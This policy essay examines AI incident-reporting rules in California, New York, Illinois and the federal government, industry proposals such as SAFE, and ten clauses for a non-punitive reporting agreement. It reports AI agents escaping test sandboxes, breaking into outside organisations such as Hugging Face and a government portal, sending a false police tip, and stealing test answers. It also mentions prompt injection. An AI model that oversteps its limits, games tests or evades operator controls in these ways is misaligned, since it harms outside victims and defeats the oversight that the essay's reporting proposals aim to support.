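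Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover the later 2026 incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one that May in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Reuters tied those agents to OpenAI. From January 2027, California must send its legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names. If officials keep their current reading of the definition, the first summary could list no incidents for a year in which AI models broke into the systems of at least five outside organisations.

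An empty record would also leave it unclear whether there had been no incidents to report or companies had failed to report them. California's new rule for self-driving cars requires companies to say when they have nothing to report, but its AI law, SB 53, does not. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that no leading developer had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she added.

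Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to answer difficult questions before it reports, when the report is meant to help answer them. For example, it is hard to tell whether an agent "deceived" its developer without an investigation. They would instead require a report when an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They argue that a wide definition is manageable because the reports are so short.

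A developer may also have nothing to report because it has not looked carefully for risks. California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but it does not specify how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty triggered only by a risk assessment, with no minimum standard for that assessment, gives a company an incentive to do a poor one or none at all. The company Arlen and Kraakman describe had a similar incentive not to monitor its employees when monitoring increased its expected fines.

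The law offers a partial safeguard. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use, and can be fined for not following it. A developer that promised quarterly assessments and did none would be breaking the law. But developers write their own frameworks, so the risk of a fine gives them a reason to promise less.

Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did, and the audit checks compliance with the developer's own framework. New York does not require audits, but its new office can write further rules, including requirements for information after an incident. It could use this power to ask for more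 detail than the short statement the act requires.

The laws also miss events that involve less powerful models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that risk depends on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has, and that a threshold based on computing power captures none of these. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never learn of an incident, so they want reporting duties to extend to the other companies in the supply chain.

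### What protects a developer that reports

The states protect those who report mainly by keeping the reports secret. Journalists and competitors can't obtain an incident report through a public-records request, and published summaries must leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken a developer's security. Members of the public can also report confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report itself. But the office only has to review developers' reports.

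Officials can still share the reports with one another. California may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who brings cases under the act. Illinois requires developers to send their reports directly to the Attorney General. In aviation, by contrast, NASA collects pilots' reports, and the FAA generally may not use them as evidence in enforcement cases.

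The state laws fine developers for failing to report an incident, making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or not following their own frameworks, but not for the incident itself. An honest report is therefore safe under these laws unless it shows that the developer broke its own framework or had earlier misled the public. That is a real risk, because a useful report explains which safeguards failed.

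Incident reports can also expose companies to action under other laws. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove a case. Exempting reports from public-records requests doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy, and a state can't bind federal agencies such as the FTC. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reporting less burdensome.

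### What protects an employee who speaks up

California bars frontier developers from punishing employees for disclosing a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists.

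Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. They must show the disclosures to their directors and officers every quarter, except to anyone a disclosure accuses. An employee who sues has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. This burden matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

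The narrow definition of an incident also weakens this protection. Staff outside the covered group have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the law. If OpenAI had no duty to report the breach at Hugging Face, an employee who complained about OpenAI's silence would have had a weaker claim than one who exposed an unlawful cover-up.

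Illinois gives covered employees similar rights and also lets them report to its emergency management agency. It also changed its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI act. New York dropped such protections from the final version of its act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still prohibits retaliation against people who report illegal or dangerous practices. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

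OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, called the company's initial reasons weak and cited Wall Street Journal reporting that linked the dismissals to a leak investigation. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust but did not say what it was. Whether California's law would protect someone in that position depends on what they disclosed, if anything, and to whom.

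### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order told agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

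National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines two central terms. A **control incident** occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to limit a task or keep humans in charge. A **control near miss** is an event that did not become an incident, although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

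Neither definition requires an injury, deception or any effect outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, since the agents left their sandbox without instructions to do so. Hoefer thinks Anthropic's visa applications probably also qualify, because the model was supposed to work on a practice form. The false tip to the Philadelphia police resembles one of the guidance's examples, unauthorised communication with an outside party. A developer applying these definitions would have had several incidents to report from 2026, while California's law may not have required it to report any.

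The word "uninstructed" leaves some room for gaming. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an adversary directed it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads (a "prompt injection"). The distinction is sensible because an agent tricked by an adversary needs a different remedy from one that exceeds its task on its own. But the developer investigates the cause, so it could keep an event out of its count by attributing it to an outside attacker. Self-driving car companies have similar discretion when they decide why a test driver took over.

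Good records would make such a decision easier to check. The agencies ask developers to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. They also ask developers to preserve the model's weights and the training or testing environment to the extent an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An outside auditor could then test the developer's explanation against the original evidence.

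The guidance recommends that developers voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. It can't give them immunity in return, because a voluntary document doesn't bind courts, prosecutors or other agencies. A developer that follows it closely would create a detailed record of its own failures with no assurance about who might use it. Careful companies may accept that risk because they need the records to prevent another incident, but the guidance gives reluctant ones little reason to do so.

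The US government is still working out how AI incidents should be reported. Hoefer writes that the White House's task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. In November NIST announced plans to update its main guidance on incident response and to examine how organisations should share information about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

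### Bills in Congress and the leaked Anthropic draft

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA reported in September that existing rules apply only in particular circumstances. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. A company may have no duty to report alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if the behaviour affects neither investors nor personal data.

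One bill before Congress in September would have required developers to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and one version would have let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence of those steps. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among congressional offices leaked to the press. Wiblin says the bill would have barred states from requiring AI companies to report incidents, publish their safety plans and tests, or get independent evaluations. He thinks this would have cancelled most of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted.

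Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied publicly, and the blogger thezvi reproduced and criticized the reply. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that a common standard makes sense for incident reporting. The draft left whistleblower laws to the states and required developers to report when a model "breaks containment and gains access to outside systems". Cimino said Anthropic was considering stricter reporting requirements.

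The draft's containment rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to prove deception or catastrophic risk, so on reporting the draft was better than the state laws in at least one respect. The rule might not have covered the false police tip, because that model was already working on public websites and had no containment to break. Elsewhere, the draft kept California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Cimino confirmed that it had copied them from state law. Thezvi objected that these thresholds were plainly too high after the Hugging Face breach.

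Developers reasonably want to avoid filing several different reports about the same event, and the three state laws already provide for this. Each lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require a copy of the report, and Illinois would recognise only a federal standard that also required independent audits. Congress could therefore create a single reporting standard without overriding the states, although each state would decide whether to recognise it.

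Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law. The changes Cimino described would make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He did not promise to preserve the states' power to require incident reports.

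## What should a non-punitive reporting agreement for AI contain?

A non-punitive reporting agreement is a binding promise not to penalise honest, prompt reports, with stated exceptions. No authority had made AI developers such a promise when they disclosed their incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026. The promise can be a contract, a regulator's published policy or a statute, but it binds only those who make it. An industry group, for example, can promise that its members will keep a report confidential, but not that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) won't subpoena the report.

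### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides, and divided the design of a reporting system into seven choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others may report to a regulator, another agency, a company or an independent body |
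| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the danger had developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or required by law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

The goal of a reporting agreement largely determines its other terms. People who want to learn from failures need many reports, including reports of trivial events, often from whoever made the mistake. They therefore offer confidentiality, avoid penalties and choose a recipient that can't punish anyone. An authority that wants accountability needs to know which company did what, so it usually requires named companies to report serious harm to a regulator. If one report has to serve both purposes, the company's lawyers have good reason to remove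 the details that other engineers could learn from. This conflict explains why Wei and Heim found few systems that combine the two goals.

The confidential reporting system NASA runs for aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents, but its design has not worked everywhere. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar NASA system, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

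Legal duties to report can cover companies that would not report voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

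### The SAFE draft

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI identified its models as the intruders at Hugging Face, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report cases in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. A developer would have to report even if it had believed the target was simulated. The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

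| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

SAFE invites developers to take part, along with cloud providers, independent researchers and companies that use AI agents. That breadth is useful because, as Matias and Zhang note, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and about half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

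The draft has no safe harbour. It states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the records that members preserve for SAFE. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity firms' habit of sharing threat information, and an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But a SAFE report would often describe what the member's own agent did, which is more embarrassing and more useful to someone suing the member than the account of an attacker's actions in a typical threat report.

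OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published the SAFE draft, so SAFE would not have bound the two developers with the most serious known incidents. In September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

Critics also object to who would receive the reports. Pilots report to NASA, but SAFE members would report to the alliance itself, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote about the aviation system for CircleID, argues that SAFE has no public, non-commercial institution to fill NASA's role. The Linux Foundation answers that SAFE would have independent governance and that no single company would control its findings. That would stop one company from dominating,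 but companies with similar interests could still decide together what to publish.

### Should near misses be compulsory?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member may use what it receives only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, but this limit binds only the members. When an incident exposes a weakness, they could also share the weakness without describing the incident.

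The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argued that near misses should generally be reported through voluntary channels. It warned that broad legal reporting duties would overwhelm authorities with reports of little value, and that vague ones would lead companies to report inconsistently. It also warned that companies will share less with one another if doing so can oblige them to tell a regulator.

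GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, took the opposite view in September. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by GovAI's Zaheed Kara, recommends making near-miss reports compulsory and covering incidents in training, testing and internal use. Kara argues that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public had learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators. The brief also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, and for trials of safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

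Both sides accept that near misses are valuable. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a developer with four harmful incidents a year would have 1,200 near misses, more than any agency could investigate. The Forum is right about the volume of reports, though its members also have an interest in keeping the duty to report narrow.

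An agreement can require reports without punishing the people who make them. Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected those who did, and reports rose sharply. A similar rule for AI could require companies to report in full any near miss that could have affected someone outside the company, and to summarize the others monthly. Wei and Heim note wide agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt.

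### Ten clauses

An agreement that protects honest reporters without protecting wrongdoing needs at least the following clauses.

1. Reports go to a body that neither regulates AI developers nor belongs to them, so that reporters can trust it. In the United States, the standards institute NIST is a plausible choice because it can't fine anyone, and earlier bills in Congress proposed voluntary AI reporting there. The White House task force now working on reporting standards is a poor one. The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chairman also sits on the task force, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The recipient should also accept reports from outsiders and pass them to every developer affected, since researchers who find a flaw often tell only one company, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated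 Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out.

2. The agreement covers any significant action by a model that breaks its operator's limits without instructions, including near misses and events in training or testing. Narrower categories leave gaps. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the event fitted neither security breaches nor serious harm, the categories in the EU's code of practice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The definition needs worked examples too. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that avoided a vague duty by denying that faults were safety defects, including one that later recalled cars for the same faults.

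3. A short first report is due within four business days of a reasonable belief that a covered event has occurred, and the analysis can follow later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume a company already knows the cause. Splitting the report avoids this. The laws in New York and Illinois also start the clock at a reasonable belief.

4. Nobody may use the report to penalise the developer or the staff involved, and the regulator waives the fine for an honest error. Where a developer broke a rule through carelessness, the fine is reduced instead, and in every case the developer gives up whatever it saved by breaking the rule. The facts stay open to anyone who can prove them from other evidence. Keeping the report itself out of court would require a statute. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more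 likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

5. Deliberate violations, recklessness, concealment and false statements forfeit protection. Without this clause, a developer could run a test it knew to be unsafe and report the result. Someone other than the official who handles the report should decide whether an exclusion applies, and should give written reasons.

6. Developers preserve the records needed to reconstruct an event. SAFE lists nine categories, including prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and any human approvals. Companies that fear lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records on purpose, so the agreement has to set a minimum. TinyFish adds that an event whose evidence isn't on the list may never count as an incident, which is a reason to revise the list regularly.

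7. The developer stops the dangerous activity at once, submits a repair plan and shows within 90 days that the repair works. Protection ends if the activity continues. Southwest Airlines disclosed its missed inspections and then flew the same aircraft for another eight days. The recipient must be able to alert an authority with the power to stop the activity.

8. The developer tells any identifiable victim within 24 hours, through a contact who will read the message. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI later said that it should have been much faster.

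9. Inspectors check a random sample of reports against the original records, and check developers that report nothing most often. Otherwise a developer could file a false report, or none, with little fear of being caught.

10. Nobody ranks developers by their number of reports. The recipient publishes totals only alongside the amount of activity and the share of records each developer searched. Otherwise the developer that looks hardest for incidents will look the most dangerous.

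Governments have come closest to discussing clause 4. In November, members of Trump's AI task force considered ways for critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and energy firms, to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Accounts differ on whom the relief would cover. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, describes a request that agencies limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Under Geller's narrower description, Hugging Face would have qualified but OpenAI would not.

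### Three reports of the same incident

Suppose a developer called Alder tests an agent's hacking skills. Because of a wrong network setting, the agent leaves the test environment and copies 300 customer records from another company, Birch. A competent engineer could easily make this configuration mistake. The usual fine is $10 million, and Birch's losses come to $500,000.

In the first case, an engineer notices the intrusion on a Monday. Alder stops the test, tells Birch on Tuesday and files a short report on Thursday. It keeps its logs and corrects the setting. The regulator waives the fine and can't use the report against Alder or the engineer. Alder still compensates Birch.

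In the second case, a monitoring system raises a serious alert on 1 March, and a manager leaves it in a queue behind other work. On 20 April an outside researcher writes to Alder about the intrusion, and Alder files a truthful report the next day. Alder has missed the deadline by more than six weeks, and the researcher would probably have exposed the incident anyway. Alder might get 10% off the fine for a complete account. The regulator can't use the report to fine Alder, but it can rely on the researcher's evidence. Birch can use the report in a lawsuit, because Birch would probably have learned of the intrusion without Alder's help.

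If the manager had kept quiet to avoid bad publicity, that would be concealment, and Alder would lose all protection. If nobody had opened the alert, Alder could argue that it didn't know about the incident until April. The agreement should therefore count the reporting period from when a serious alert is raised, so that developers can't gain time by leaving alerts unread.

In the third case, Alder files on time but writes that the agent stopped at Birch's login page, although staff had seen it copy the records. A random check six months later uncovers the copying. Alder pays the full fine and a further penalty for the false report. The regulator and Birch can both use that report as evidence.

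| | Prompt and honest | Late, after an outsider noticed | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | None | $9 million | $10 million and a further penalty |
| Regulator may use the report to penalise Alder | No | No | Yes |
| Birch may use the report in court | No, but it can seek the logs | Yes | Yes |
| Alder owes Birch compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for staff who spoke up | Yes | Yes | Yes |

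The waiver in the first case also reduces the incentive to lie in the third. With the waiver, an honest report costs Alder $500,000. If inspectors check one report in five and always catch a lie when they check, lying is more expensive on average than honesty once a discovered lie costs more than $2.5 million, and the ordinary fine is enough to ensure that. Without the waiver, an honest report would cost $10.5 million, and a discovered lie would have to cost more than $52.5 million.

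### The same rules inside a company

Alder can't report an incident until its engineer reports it internally. A promise not to punish the company does little for an engineer whose manager can withhold a promotion, so the agreement should also bar the employer from punishing employees who report.

Some companies already have such rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and requires managers to pass issues on promptly. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline and tells employees they may go to government agencies. But its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle potential violations. The Indian Express reports that, under a process OpenAI introduced in September, senior safety leaders decide whether reported model misbehaviour needs further investigation. A reporting agreement should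 therefore give engineers another route for reports that would embarrass those leaders.

Engineers should be able to report directly to an independent recipient, which would know their names but not reveal them. Full anonymity would protect them more, but investigators would find it hard to ask them questions. When the company files its own report, it should describe people's roles without naming them. Wei and Heim cite evidence that staff are less willing to report problems even internally when the law requires their employer to pass on names.

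Retaliation is hard to prove when it takes the form of a poor appraisal or being left off an important project. The agreement could bar managers from considering a report when deciding pay, promotion or assignments, and require the company to justify any setback to a reporter's career in the two years after the report. An auditor could compare reporters' promotions with those of similar colleagues, though a small company would have too few reporters for a reliable comparison. Bonuses should not depend on a low incident count, because then a whole team would lose money when one member reported an incident.

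The protection should cover the engineer who made the mistake as well as the colleague who noticed it. If a company dismissed the person who chose Alder's network setting, the next person to get a setting wrong would have reason to fix it without reporting it. The company could still punish recklessness, but the engineer's manager should not judge it, since the manager may have set the deadline that led to the shortcut. In aviation, labour unions help run some reporting programmes. Wei and Heim note that unions hardly exist in the AI industry, so staff might instead elect a representative to the panel that decides such cases.

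### Capture, secrecy and victims' claims

The most serious objection is that the industry would come to control the system. The US aviation regulator works closely with airlines through its voluntary programmes, and Wei and Heim warn that similar closeness in AI could raise concerns about regulatory capture. Written reasons, random checks, and separating the recipient of reports from the officials who grant leniency all make a repeat of the Southwest case less likely. They don't make independent experts easier to find. NASA bars its analysts from holding airline jobs, but a comparable rule for AI would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best.

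Developers could also threaten to leave a voluntary scheme that treated them strictly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests having developers pay a deposit, which they get back gradually if they take part in good faith. That would make leaving expensive, but a developer that expected strict treatment could still refuse to join unless the law required it to.

Accascina worries that whoever builds the first reporting system will decide what counts as an incident for everyone else. He notes that private bodies took over the coordination of internet addresses after 1998 but didn't gain international legitimacy until 2016. Giving public institutions a say in the definitions from the start would help, and it wouldn't require giving them access to confidential reports.

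Critics can reasonably complain that the existing arrangements are secretive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how the Frontier Model Forum's agreement worked in practice were unclear. The Forum's brief of May 2026 reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge them. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making their lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire. The developer could correct errors and point out dangers, but someone else would decide what to publish.

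Removing names from reports works less well in AI than in aviation because there are so few leading developers. A summary of an incident in which an agent broke into a model-hosting company to steal test answers would identify OpenAI without naming it. An AI agreement can therefore promise that an honest report won't be used to punish the developer, but it can't reliably promise anonymity. Developers would still have to weigh the damage to their reputations.

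The agreement would also weaken some victims' claims. In the first case, Birch learns of the intrusion within a day, receives compensation and can seek the logs, but it can't use Alder's own account of what went wrong. That account might be the best evidence that managers had ignored earlier warnings. Birch is still better off than if Alder had stayed silent and it had never learned of the intrusion. Victims who would have found out anyway give up evidence and gain little, so the use limit should not apply to their lawsuits once an outsider has discovered the incident. Even then, a victim may struggle to prove that an outsider would have found it in time.
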